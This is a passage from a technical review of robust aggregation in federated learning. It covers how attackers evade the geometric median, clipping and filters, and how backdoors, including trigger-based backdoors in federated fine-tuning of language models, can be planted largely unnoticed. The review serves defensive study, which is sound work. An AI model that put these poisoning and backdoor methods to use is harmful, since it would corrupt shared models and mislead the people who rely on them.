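| CH-MNIST, trimmed mean | 17 | 69 | 69 |
| CH-MNIST, coordinate-wise median | 17 | 57 | 63 |

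Keeping honest updates secret gives only limited protection. In one test with 100 clients, the partly informed attacker correctly guessed the direction of change for 76% of the parameters. Random updates with the same spread as the honest ones had almost no effect on MNIST, which suggests that the damage comes from the corrupted updates sharing a direction. The attacks became effective once about 10–15% of clients were corrupted.

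Fang and colleagues also let the server keep the model from the round with the lowest test error. This cut the coordinate-wise median's error on MNIST from 28% to 11% against the partly informed attacker, but left it at 32% against the fully informed one. They did not test the geometric median.

Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr followed in 2021 with two attacks that account for distance tests. As *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes them, Min-Max limits the poisoned update's largest distance to any honest update, and Min-Sum limits the sum of its distances to all the honest updates. In the noise model above, an update can move a full standard deviation in every parameter before it is further from the honest updates than they are from one another. That is nearly four times the shift needed for the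 full effect on the geometric median when a fifth of the clients are corrupted.

### Tests from 2026

Shome and Eiers tested the attacks of Baruch and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues, along with two others. They used three datasets, corrupted 9 of 25 clients, and gave all clients data from the same source. Their own defence, CRAFT, compresses each update and measures how the compression distorts it. It then takes a coordinate-wise median that gives less weight to updates whose distortion differs from the majority's.

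CRAFT had the highest accuracy in 7 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best rule in the other 11. Staying close to the best rule is useful when the server doesn't know which attack to expect. The comparison covered six other rules, including the plain average, Krum and the coordinate-wise median, but not the geometric median.

Shome and Eiers argue that a perturbation small enough to escape notice is also less likely to affect the model much. This trade-off is less reassuring over a full training run than in a single round, because the attacker can repeat the same small perturbation thousands of times.

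### Why do small biases add up?

A bias in a constant direction accumulates over rounds, while the noise in honest clients' gradients changes direction and partly cancels. Suppose 100 clients send gradients with noise of standard deviation σ in some parameter, so their average has noise of 0.1σ. Attackers then add a constant bias of 0.01σ to the average, which is a tenth of the noise in any one round. After T rounds, ignoring the step size, the noise has moved the parameter by about 0.1σ√T and the bias by 0.01σT. The two are equal after 100 rounds, and after 10,000 rounds the bias has moved the parameter ten times as far.

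This calculation assumes that the loss is flat in that direction. If the loss is ½μθ² for a parameter θ, the honest gradient μθ grows as the model drifts away from the optimum. The drift stops when this gradient cancels the bias b, at a distance of b/μ. The gradient there has size b, no more than the error in a single round, which agrees with the earlier convergence theorem. However, that theorem bounds only the gradient, not the distance from the best model. When the curvature μ is small, both the distance b/μ and the excess loss b²/(2μ) can be large.

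Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule can avoid this problem if it does not use information about which client sent which update in earlier rounds. The geometric median, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and Krum are all rules of this kind. Even if all clients draw their data from the same source, there are optimisation problems on which such a rule leaves an excess loss of at least order δσ²/μ, however long training lasts.

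Suppose the server receives about 90 zeros and 10 tens from 100 clients in every round. Every client could be honest, with a noisy gradient that happens to be 10 one time in ten, in which case the true gradient is 1. Or the true gradient could be 0, with the same ten corrupted clients sending 10 every round. A server that processes each round separately cannot distinguish these cases, so in at least one of them its answer is wrong by at least 0.5 in every round. If it keeps a record of what each client sent, it can soon distinguish them, because the tens move from client to client in the first case and always come from the same clients in the second.

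To be convincing, the attackers must also imitate the random variation in the number of tens. The theorem therefore requires a minimum number of corrupted clients, which is about 32 for 1,000 rounds. Memory helps only if the corrupted clients stay the same, so an attacker who could take over different clients in each round, or keep returning under new names, would defeat rules with memory too. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance.

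### Momentum as a defence

The simplest way to use memory is client momentum, in which each client sends the running average

m_new = (1 − β) × (new gradient) + β × m_old.

With β = 0.9, this averages roughly the last ten gradients. If the noise is independent from round to round, its variance falls by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β) = 19, and its standard deviation falls from σ to 0.23σ.

In the example with zeros and tens, momentum separates the two cases. If everyone is honest, the running averages cluster around 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. If ten clients are corrupted and keep sending 10, the honest averages are all at 0 and the corrupted clients stand out. Because momentum reduces the spread of the honest averages, attackers have to make smaller shifts to stay hidden. When a fifth of the clients are corrupted, momentum reduces the maximum shift in the geometric median from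 0.26σ to 0.06σ per parameter.

The price is that old gradients describe old models. The more momentum the clients use, the smaller the server's steps must be, or the running averages lag too far behind. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that with suitable settings, the average squared gradient after T rounds is of order

√(σ²(1/n + δ)/T),

which falls to zero as training continues. With 100 clients and 10% corruption, 1/n + δ is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so reaching the same bound takes 11 times as many rounds as it would without attackers.

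The theorem requires a rule whose squared error shrinks in proportion to δ. Centred clipping qualifies for δ up to 0.1, though with a constant of 4,000. The geometric median does not qualify because it can be biased even when every client is honest. But the spread among honest clients also limits its error, so momentum reduces that error too.

*Variance reduction* corrects for the lag. The client evaluates each new batch of examples on both the previous model and the current one, and uses the difference to bring its running average up to date. Karimireddy and colleagues' bound then falls as 1/T^(2/3) instead of 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. Making the bound ten times smaller takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times for ordinary momentum.

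They tested momentum on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. Eleven clients were corrupted in the test with reversed gradients, and five in the other tests. Without momentum, small hidden shifts much reduced the accuracy of every robust rule, including centred clipping and the three-pass geometric median of Pillutla and colleagues. Momentum generally improved all the rules. Centred clipping did best in almost every experiment, and with momentum its accuracy came very close to that of training without attackers, under both small hidden shifts and reversed gradients.

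These results apply to clients with similar data. Momentum averages out random noise, but it doesn't remove lasting differences between clients. If one hospital treats older patients than the rest, its running average will keep differing from theirs, and an attacker can send updates that differ by a similar amount without standing out.

### How did clipping and filtering hold up?

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) then attacked centred clipping itself in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*. Their poisoned gradients point away from the honest ones and are just short enough to escape clipping. On CIFAR-10 with a clipping threshold of 10, five corrupted clients out of 50 reduced accuracy from 66% to 11%, barely better than guessing. When the attacker did not know the honest gradients, accuracy still fell to 14%.

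The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold T either, because the server shortens any vector longer than T to length T without changing its direction. Suppose the server clips around zero and a tenth of the clients send vectors of length T directly opposite to the honest average. They can reverse the step if the honest average is shorter than T/9, which is about 1.1 for T = 10.

A lower threshold reduces this risk, but it can slow or prevent learning. The table shows percentage accuracy when 10% of clients are corrupted and an attacker who knows the honest gradients uses the most damaging version of the attack.

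| Clipping threshold | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 | 78 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 84 | 78 | 40 | 12 |
| 10 | 84 | 58 | 66 | 8 |
| 100 | 85 | 0 | 64 | 7 |

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, a threshold of 1 lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point and worked well under attack. On CIFAR-10, no threshold both kept accuracy good when there was no attack and protected against one. Bucketing did not help on a dataset of handwritten characters, where accuracy fell from 92% to 10% when 5% of clients were corrupted.

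These results don't refute the combination that Karimireddy and colleagues recommend. Yang and colleagues describe a version of centred clipping that clips every gradient around zero, whereas the original clips around the previous round's aggregate, and their description includes no client momentum. Both changes make the attack easier. Clipping around zero requires a threshold as large as the honest gradients, but with a good estimate as the centre, the threshold can be as small as the spread of those gradients.

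Yang and colleagues also defeated three rules that filter out suspicious clients, this time by planting backdoors, which make a model misbehave on chosen inputs. They kept each poisoned update no further from the honest updates than the honest updates were from each other. One of the rules, FLDetector, predicts each client's next update from past rounds and flags clients that deviate from the prediction. The attack gave corrupted and honest clients similar suspicion scores, so using past rounds does not by itself guarantee that a server will detect corrupted clients.

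Another of the filters tested uses client momentum, which made the adaptive attack less reliable but did not stop it. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of clients corrupted and an attacker who had full knowledge of the honest gradients, the backdoor succeeded 91% of the time without momentum, 81% with β = 0.9 and 71% with β = 0.99.

### Clients who want a model closer to their own goal

Some clients may misreport without wanting to ruin the model. A hospital might exaggerate its update to pull the aggregate in a direction that suits its own patients. A rule is *strategyproof* if no client can bring the aggregate closer to that client's true target by misreporting.

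The ordinary median of single numbers is strategyproof when the number of clients is odd. If a client's target is above the median, reporting a higher number changes nothing, and reporting a number below the median can only move the result away from the target. By contrast, one client can move the mean anywhere. El-Mhamdi and colleagues study where the geometric median falls between these extremes. They measure a client's gain as the distance between the aggregate and the client's target under honest reporting, divided by the smallest distance the client can achieve by misreporting.

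The gain can exceed one, as in this example with three clients. The first client is at (−1, −1.73), the second is extremely far to the right, and the third has its target at (−1, 1.73). Three unit pulls cancel only if they are 120° apart, so if the third client is honest, the aggregate is at (0, 0), which is 2 away from that client's target.

The third client can do better by not reporting its true target. It can balance the pulls towards the other two clients wherever those pulls are 120° apart, which is the case everywhere on the line that runs from the first client through (0, 0) and beyond. The point on this line closest to the target is (0.5, 0.87), at a distance of 1.73. By reporting that point, the client moves the aggregate there and gains a factor of 2/1.73, or about 1.15. Honesty is not optimal here because an honest client pulls straight towards its target, which does not lead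 to the closest point it can reach.

In other arrangements, the gain has no finite limit, because disagreement among the other clients can stretch a client's reachable set into a long, thin ellipse. If the ellipse is Λ times as long as it is wide, the largest possible gain in two dimensions approaches

(1 + Λ)/(2√Λ)

as the number of clients grows. This is 1 for a circle, 1.25 for Λ = 4 and 4.1 for Λ = 64, and it grows without limit as Λ does.

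A client can gain a large factor by misreporting while moving the aggregate only a small distance. To gain a factor of 4.1, its target must lie in a specific place just outside the ellipse, where the distances are small. Misreporting can bring the aggregate closer to the target by at most the length of the reachable set, which shrinks as more clients take part. For a target far outside that set, the factor is close to 1.

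El-Mhamdi and colleagues also prove that a client's gain is limited when the population is large and random. If the other clients' vectors are drawn independently from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, with high probability no client's gain exceeds a limit that depends only on that distribution. The limit is at most Λ, which is now the ratio between the highest and lowest curvature of the expected distance at its minimum. This ratio is close to 1 if the population is spread about equally in every direction.

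The incentive to misreport can be stronger if clients care most about the parameters on which they disagree. If Λ is 64 and a client gives the contested direction four times the weight of the other, its largest possible gain rises from 4.1 to about 16. The incentive can also grow as more clients misreport. A strategic client does best by reporting a vector closer to the line along which the others already disagree. If many clients do this, the reports concentrate further along that line, and the next client to misreport gains more.

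The *skewed geometric median* counters this by rescaling the space before computing the median and undoing the rescaling afterwards. The right scaling weakens pulls along contested directions and strengthens them along others. If it makes the curvature equal in every direction, then in the limit of a large population, a client that values all parameters equally gains nothing by misreporting. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether such a scaling always exists and how to compute it. The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof for individual clients but not for groups, and it can produce an aggregate outside the convex hull of the updates.

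### What if most clients are corrupted?

Random selection of clients can give corrupted ones a majority in some rounds even when most clients overall are honest. Malinovskii (2026) proves in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* that a method can tolerate this by clipping gradient differences. Clients report the change in their gradients since the previous model, and the server limits the length of each change.

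This limit can be tight without harming honest clients, because an honest gradient that changes at a rate of at most L cannot change by more than L times the distance the model has just moved. The model moves very little near the end of training, so even a round with a corrupted majority can then add only a small error to the server's estimate. A rule that aggregates whole gradients does not limit the error in this way.

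A permanent majority of corrupted clients is a more fundamental problem. Suppose only 30 of 100 clients are honest. The other 70 can form two more groups of 30, each as consistent as the honest one, so the server has three equally credible groups to choose from. If their centres are all at least a distance M apart, any single vector the server returns is at least M/2 from two of them. The attackers can make M as large as they like, so no rule that returns one vector can guarantee a bounded error. Choosing the largest group would not help, since the attackers could add their ten remaining clients to one of their own groups.

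However, the server could return all three centres and guarantee that one of them is right. Computer scientists call this *list decoding*. The list has to grow as the honest share shrinks, because if a fraction γ of the clients is honest, the clients can form up to 1/γ separate groups as large as the honest one. LiD-FL, a framework published in 2025, applies list decoding to federated learning. The server keeps a list of models and guarantees that at least one performs well, even if most clients are corrupted.

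Someone still has to choose a candidate from the list, and the updates alone are not enough to make that choice. A server with a small set of trusted examples can test every candidate on them. If the server has no trusted data, an honest hospital can test the candidates on its own patients' data and keep the one that works best there, but the server cannot know which hospital's choice to recommend to the others.

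## Can updates with bounded pull still plant a backdoor?

A hospital that tests a model on its own patients' data will notice a general loss of accuracy but may miss a *backdoor*, a flaw that makes the model give an answer of the attacker's choice on a few special inputs and behave normally on ordinary ones. The special inputs may contain a *trigger*, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image or a particular phrase in a question, or they may be of a rare kind. Researchers therefore report both main-task accuracy, which is the accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the attack success rate, which is the share of special inputs that get the attacker's answer.

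A plain average offers little protection because an attacker can enlarge its update to cancel out the averaging. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, eight corrupted ones achieved a 50% success rate, according to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). Attackers who only poisoned their data needed 400 participants to match that rate. The geometric median removes the advantage of enlarged updates, but an update of ordinary size can still carry a backdoor.

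### Why doesn't a bound on distance limit behaviour?

A linear model scores an image by multiplying each pixel by a parameter and adding up the results. Suppose one corner pixel is 0 in every ordinary image and 1 in every image with the trigger. Adding 5 to that pixel's parameter raises the score of every triggered image by 5 and leaves all other scores unchanged. The honest clients' gradients for this parameter are zero, because the pixel is always 0 in their images and so the parameter never affects their loss.

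The geometric median limits how far colluders can move the aggregate, but they still choose the direction. In the earlier example with a million parameters and 10% corruption, that limit was about 112σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the honest noise in each parameter. Spread evenly over the model, a shift of that size would move each parameter by 0.11σ, but the colluders can put all of it into the trigger's parameter.

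The attackers can also plant the backdoor slowly. On the main task, a small constant bias stops moving the model once the honest gradient grows large enough to cancel it. For the trigger's parameter, the honest gradient stays at zero, so an attacker who shifts the parameter by 0.05 per round brings it to 5 after 100 rounds.

In a neural network, ordinary and special inputs share parameters, so honest training can wear a backdoor away. But the change needed to plant one may be small, as Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, prove under certain conditions. They start from adversarial examples, which are inputs that a model misclassifies after a slight alteration. If alterations of length at most ε fool the model on m rare inputs, then changing the weights of a single layer by at most

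ε√m/ρ

makes the model misclassify all m inputs without any alteration. Its outputs on the ordinary examples stay exactly the same. Here ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of that layer's activations, and it measures how easily the layer can tell the examples apart. With ε = 0.1, m = 100 and ρ = 5, a change of 0.2 is enough.

In the proof, the new weights give each rare input the output that its altered version had before. This requires the activations of all the examples to be linearly independent, so the layer needs at least as many inputs as there are examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the layer would have to be unusually wide. The theorem explains how a small change can plant a backdoor, but it doesn't cover most networks in use.

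### Tests of the geometric median in 2020

In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested RFA, the geometric-median method of Pillutla and colleagues, against a distributed backdoor. Each corrupted client trains on only part of the trigger, and the global model learns to respond to the whole trigger. They compared this with a single attacker who trains on the whole trigger. The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and a set of loan records divided among 51 clients by US state. Ten clients took part in each round, including four corrupted clients in the distributed attack, or three on the loan data.

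The distributed attack succeeded against RFA on all four datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, the single attacker failed for at least 80 rounds. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distributed attack worked much faster and had a much higher success rate than the single attacker. On the loan data, the single attacker took more than 20 rounds longer than the distributed attack. Xie and colleagues plot these success rates over time but don't report main-task accuracy under RFA. For the image datasets, they started the attacks only after the model had converged, because poisoning from the beginning kept main-task accuracy low.

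"DBA: Distributed Backdoor Attacks against Federated Learning" attributes the distributed attack's greater success against RFA to distance. On MNIST, the four distributed updates were on average 1.0 to 1.5 from the geometric median, compared with 2.6 for the single attacker's. RFA divides each update's weight by its distance from the median, so each distributed client got about twice the single attacker's weight. But the experiment kept only the total number of poisoned pixels about equal, and a rule that limits each client's pull gives four corrupted clients more influence than one. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much splitting the trigger helps by itself.

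The distributed backdoor also lasted longer under plain averaging. When the attackers sent enlarged updates on MNIST and then stopped, the distributed backdoor's success rate was still 89% after 50 rounds, while the single attacker's backdoor had fallen to 21%.

Wang and colleagues needed far fewer corrupted clients. Their *edge-case* backdoors target natural inputs that are very unlikely to appear in the training or test data, and use no artificial trigger. In the CIFAR-10 test, the model learned to classify photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Other tests used sevens from old Swedish church records, labelled as ones, and favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, labelled as negative.

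The CIFAR-10 test used ten of 200 clients per round and started from a model with 77.7% accuracy. One attacker took part in every tenth round, so only 1% of all updates were corrupted. RFA slowed the attack, but Wang and colleagues found that even an attacker who only poisoned its data could plant the backdoor by taking part in many rounds. An attacker who also kept its update close to the current global model got past every defence they tested, including Krum, which could even strengthen the attack by choosing the poisoned update.

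In another test, the attack became less effective as honest clients held more of the rare images with correct labels, although it remained fairly strong when they held half of these images. This supports the explanation that such backdoors succeed because few honest clients train on the targeted inputs.

### Language models and low-rank adapters

A language model has billions of parameters, so clients that fine-tune one together usually send only small *adapters*. The common method, LoRA, keeps a weight matrix W of the original model fixed, and each client trains two thin matrices, A and B. The model then uses W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-4 adapter has 32,768 parameters instead of 16.8 million. The server aggregates the adapters like any other updates, for example with FedAvg (*ProtegoFed*, 2026).

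This means the geometric median takes less computation, but distance becomes a less reliable guide to how an update changes the model's behaviour. The server uses the entries of A and B to measure distances between updates, while the model's behaviour depends on the product of A and B. If both are single numbers, raising A from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the product by 1 when B is 10 but by 0.1 when B is 1, and the geometric median treats both steps as equally long.

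In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested RFA on 20 rounds of federated fine-tuning with ten clients, up to four of them corrupted. The table shows the percentage of inputs containing the trigger on which each of five known attacks succeeded. The plain-average columns are for LLaMA-2-7B, with attackers seeking either negative answers or refusals. Chen and colleagues don't say which task the RFA figures come from, so the comparison with plain averaging is only approximate.

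| Attack | Plain average, negative answers | Plain average, refusals | RFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 71 | 50 | 47 |
| CTBA | 92 | 91 | 91 |
| MTBA | 53 | 49 | 47 |
| Sleeper | 44 | 40 | 48 |
| VPI | 81 | 76 | 81 |

RFA gave little or no protection. Without the trigger, the attacker's answer appeared at most 3% of the time, so a user would rarely have noticed anything wrong.

Distance-based weights may explain why RFA performed much like the plain average. When updates have millions of parameters and much independent noise, they all lie at about the same distance from the aggregate, so they get about the same weight and the geometric median is close to the mean. An attacker who trains normally on a mixture of clean and poisoned data produces an update that lies at about that distance too. Chen and colleagues also observe that corrupted updates resemble one another more than honest ones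 do, which could bring them closer to the median and raise their weight.

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies a case with no malicious clients. Honest clients often train on text from public sources, where an attacker can put poisoned examples. When 10% of the training data was poisoned and scattered among ten clients, the backdoor succeeded 93% to 99.5% of the time on two 7-billion-parameter models. With 2% poisoned, it still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Main-task accuracy fell only slightly as the share of poisoned data rose.

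Bounding the distance to the honest average cannot help here, because the honest average itself contains the backdoor, and even a rule that recovered that average exactly would reproduce it. If the poisoned data reaches only some clients, the aggregation rule can still rely on a clean majority. With a tenth of the data poisoned at each affected client, the backdoor's success rate under plain averaging was below 1% when one client in ten was affected, but above 60% when four in ten were.

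Small adapters may make some backdoors harder to plant. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports that an attack was noticeably harder with adapters of rank 512 than with rank 1,024 or full fine-tuning. But Zhao and colleagues used rank 4, and their backdoors still succeeded nearly every time. The attacker in *When the Aggregator Cheats* is the server, so no aggregation rule can guard against it.

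### Does FedEAT show that the geometric median stops backdoors?

Pang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *FedEAT*, combine the geometric median with adversarial training, in which clients train on deliberately disturbed inputs. They conclude that robust aggregation makes federated language models more robust. To measure "attack success rate", they alter the wording of test questions that the finished model answers correctly and count how many answers become wrong. But their experiments include no corrupted clients and no triggers, so the results don't show whether the geometric median stops a backdoor.

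Its effect was small even on their own measure. The table shows the share of correct answers that became wrong, averaged over four tasks, without adversarial training.

| Model | Plain average | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.109 | 0.108 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.259 | 0.256 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.150 | 0.170 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.176 | 0.169 |

The geometric median did slightly better on three models and worse on Mistral. The Gemma result means little, because that model answered "yes" to every question in three of the four tasks.

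### Norm bounds and added noise

The simplest defence against a backdoor is a *norm bound*, which clips any update longer than a set limit. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) proposed combining it with a little random noise, and together they largely stopped attacks that rely on enlarged updates. Wang and colleagues found that against edge-case backdoors, a norm bound only slowed the attacker down, as RFA did. A norm bound is easy to combine with a geometric median, since the server can clip the updates before aggregating them. But the two defences overlap, because both limit what a client gains from a very long update, and neither stops a short one that points in a harmful direction.

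Noise, by contrast, can blur the small change that carries the backdoor. The server adds it after aggregating, so it works with any aggregation rule and with secure aggregation. But it also blurs everything else the model has learned from few examples. In tests by Wang and colleagues, enough noise stopped the backdoor but lowered overall accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on the Southwest planes even more.

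Chen and colleagues found the same conflict in language models. Heavy noise, meant to give a formal privacy guarantee, cut the success rate of all five attacks to zero, but the model then wrote nonsense. Milder noise, adapted to the size of the updates, left success rates of 47% to 87%.

### Filters

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Krum and a filter called FreqFed kept the backdoor's success rate near zero when fewer than half the clients had poisoned data, and accuracy dropped by one to two percentage points on average. Both failed once most clients had poisoned data. FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates and then applies a robust rule such as the median, did not stop the backdoor even when most clients were clean.

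FreqFed did much worse in tests by Chen and colleagues, where it caught only 23% of corrupted clients and rejected 52% of honest ones. One difference is that Zhao and colleagues gave all clients similar data, which makes honest updates easier to recognise. Another filter, FLAME, caught about 19% of corrupted clients and rejected half of the honest ones.

A filter like FLAME's can make a geometric median less safe. With four corrupted clients out of ten, FLAME would leave on average about 3.2 corrupted clients and 3.0 honest ones. The corrupted clients would then be in the majority, so the geometric median would break down.

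Chen and colleagues' filter, FedGraph, looks for groups of clients whose updates are unusually similar. It caught 95.5% of corrupted clients and rejected 2.3% of honest ones, which would leave a geometric median with almost no corrupted updates. With very uneven data, it caught 85%. An attacker who knows about the filter could try to make its clients' updates less alike, for example by giving them different parts of a trigger. The accuracy comparison with plain averaging may also be misleading. The model trained with FedGraph had a perplexity of 353, where lower is better, and the one trained with plain averaging had 255,749. Picking each word fragment at random from LLaMA-2's vocabulary would score 32,000, so something besides the backdoor had probably damaged the model trained with plain averaging.

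Filters also exclude honest clients with unusual data. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected any of those clients. In another test, one honest client had 588 pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum kept the backdoor out but also rejected this client, and the model classified WOW planes poorly. The geometric median also gives such clients less influence, but it doesn't discard their updates. Most filters also require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

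### Tests on held-out data

A server with its own test data can check what the combined model does instead of how far the updates moved it. *Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026) divides the clients into separate pools, aggregates each pool with a robust rule, and keeps the model that scores best on a public validation set. The geometric median can serve as the rule inside each pool. The method could also work with secure aggregation, because the test needs only each pool's combined model.

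Without an attack, the selection step lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 97% with a plain average over all clients to 96% when the server averaged within pools and chose the best pool. Accuracy fell to 84%, with or without pools, when García-Márquez and colleagues replaced the average with a rule they call "GeoMed". This rule picks the single client update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others, which is the rule that two colluding clients can defeat. Because it differs from the true geometric median, the 84% figure does not show how much accuracy a true geometric median would lose.

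Pools can confine an attacker, but the server still has to recognise the poisoned model. A backdoored model can score as well as a clean one on ordinary examples, and edge-case inputs are by definition unlikely to be in the validation set. Searching for these inputs is also hard. Wang and colleagues prove that checking whether a network agrees with the correct function on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in all cases. They also construct backdoors that cover such a tiny share of the inputs that a gradient-based search will almost certainly miss them.

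A server's operator can still test for particular failures they have reason to fear, if they have suitable examples. For poison that comes from public text, Zhao and colleagues suggest that clients clean their data before training. This works with any aggregation rule, but only if the clients are honest and can recognise the poisoned examples.

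## When does a geometric median beat a plain average in practice?

A geometric median limits the damage from large poisoned updates, but it can lose accuracy when every client is honest, and small coordinated shifts can move it further than they move a plain average. Theory doesn't settle which effect is larger on real data, but experiments that compare several rules under the same conditions partly do, at least for the datasets and attacks they cover.

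### The same attacks on both rules

*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) compared the plain average with eight robust rules. Twenty clients, five of them corrupted, trained image classifiers, and all 20 took part in every round. The researchers split the data either at random or so unevenly that every client lacked some classes. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 when clients took 50 local steps per round. Random guessing would score 10%.

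| Attack | Average, random split | Geometric median, random split | Average, uneven split | Geometric median, uneven split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 73 | 63 | 28 |
| Honest average, reversed and halved | 76 | 50 | 57 | 10 |
| Honest average, reversed and multiplied by 100 | 10 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Reversed gradients | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Flipped labels | 69 | 74 | 52 | 24 |
| Small hidden shifts | 78 | 76 | 59 | 48 |
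| Random noise | 10 | 72 | 10 | 26 |

Li and colleagues ran the same attacks on MNIST and repeated the tests on both datasets with a single gradient per round instead of 50 local steps. With randomly split data, the geometric median beat the average in 13 of the 24 tests under attack and lost in 10. With uneven data, it won 8 and lost 12. The rest were ties. The kind of attack mattered most. The geometric median won or tied every test with random noise or the hugely magnified reversal, and lost all eight tests with the halved reversal.

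In the halved reversal, five of the 20 clients send −h/2, where h is the honest average. The plain average becomes (15h − 2.5h)/20 = 0.625h, so the step is shorter but still points the right way. The geometric median can end up at −h/2 itself, which reverses the step. If honest updates have independent noise of standard deviation σ in each parameter, a quarter of the clients can hold the median anywhere within 0.35σ per parameter of h. That range includes −h/2 whenever h is shorter than about a quarter of the distance from h to a typical honest update. If the corrupted clients send −100h instead, the plain average becomes about −24h, but the extra length doesn't increase their pull on the geometric median.

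On unevenly split MNIST with 50 local steps, the geometric median scored 47% without an attack and 96.44% under an attack that used small, hidden shifts. The attack seems to have helped because the attackers' five identical updates lay close to the honest average and probably held the median there. Krum and the auto-weighted geometric median also scored 96.44% under this attack, as they would if all three rules had output the corrupted update.

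### What does robustness cost when nobody attacks?

In the tests by Li and colleagues, the geometric median was less accurate than the average in every comparison without attackers. Its accuracy was 1 to 19 percentage points lower with randomly split data and 35 to 64 points lower with uneven data.

They suggest that distance-based rules tend to select a single update, which represents the others badly when clients differ. Krum does select a single update, but a true geometric median sits on one client's update only if the other clients' pulls nearly cancel there. In a large model with independent noise, it should lie close to the mean. Yet even with randomly split data, the geometric median scored within one point of Krum in three of the four tests without attackers. Part of the measured drop in score may therefore come from a numerical method that stopped too close to a single update.

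In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) measured a much smaller loss of accuracy. With 1,000 clients and uneven CIFAR-10 data, the plain average reached 86.6% and the geometric-median method RFA reached 84.6%. The coordinate-wise median scored 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%, while the trimmed mean and a norm bound matched the average. RFA's two-point loss is close to the 1.4 points its designers measured on handwritten characters.

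Such losses can also occur when clients hold similar data. García-Márquez and colleagues tested Krum and Bulyan without attackers. The two rules lost 13 to 17 points on CIFAR-10, where every client had a similar mix of images. They lost only 1 to 5 points on a smile-recognition task in which each client held photographs of one celebrity. The faces differed between clients, but most clients probably had both smiling and unsmiling photographs.

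Overall accuracy can also hide losses on rare classes. In the test by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi where each digit was rarer than the last, the model trained with the geometric median learned only the two most common digits. Such losses matter a great deal when a model is used to detect attacks in network traffic, because the rarest attacks may be the most serious.

Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, trained an intrusion detection model on records of nine kinds of attack, divided at random among ten clients. Each client added noise to its gradients for a formal privacy guarantee, and the server took the coordinate-wise median. The F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.95 without the noise to 0.74 with the strongest privacy setting. The detection rate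 for the worst-detected class, as a percentage of the rate for the best-detected class, fell from 75% to about 20%. The model found 42 of 80 examples of shellcode (malicious code that an intruder injects) and one of five worms.

These losses were about the same with and without corrupted clients, so attackers were not the main cause. Poor tuning had also made an earlier result look much worse. At the strongest privacy setting, the F1 score was 0.007 with a fixed learning rate and 0.74 with a lower one. With milder noise, the model found at least four of the five worms, but five are too few for a reliable detection rate.

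The main experiments used the same aggregation rule throughout, so they don't separate the error added by the median from the error added by the privacy noise. The result applies only partly to the geometric median, which should add less error. The coordinate-wise median of ten normally distributed values has about 1.4 times the variance of their mean, whereas the geometric median of large, noisy updates is almost as precise as the mean. The privacy noise would still obscure rare classes under any rule. Tory and colleagues expect larger losses when only a few clients see a rare attack. The geometric median's bias against minorities would also matter then, but their random split did not test this case.

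### The ranking changes with the attack

Experiments from 2026 also show how much the ranking of aggregation rules depends on the attack. The table shows some of the percentage accuracies that Shome and Eiers measured with nine of 25 clients corrupted. DnC identifies suspicious directions among the updates, much as spectral weights do, and removes the clients that score highest along them.

| Data and attack | Plain average | Coordinate-wise median | Krum | DnC |
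|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small hidden shifts | 52 | 35 | 24 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, honest average reversed and multiplied by 10 | 10 | 14 | 48 | 51 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small hidden shifts | 55 | 84 | 89 | 88 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Min-Max | 82 | 76 | 10 | 84 |

Krum was the worst of these four rules against small hidden shifts on CIFAR-10 but the best against the same attack on Fashion-MNIST. Over three datasets and six attacks, the coordinate-wise median beat the plain average in 10 of 18 cases. It lost all six cases with the Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks, which keep poisoned updates close to the honest ones. DnC was more consistent, but the server had to supply the number of corrupted clients.

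The geometric median was not included in this comparison, but it shares the coordinate-wise median's weakness to small shifts in a common direction. It might therefore also do worse than the average under the Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks, though the gap could be quite different from the coordinate-wise median's.

### How many clients can an attacker really corrupt?

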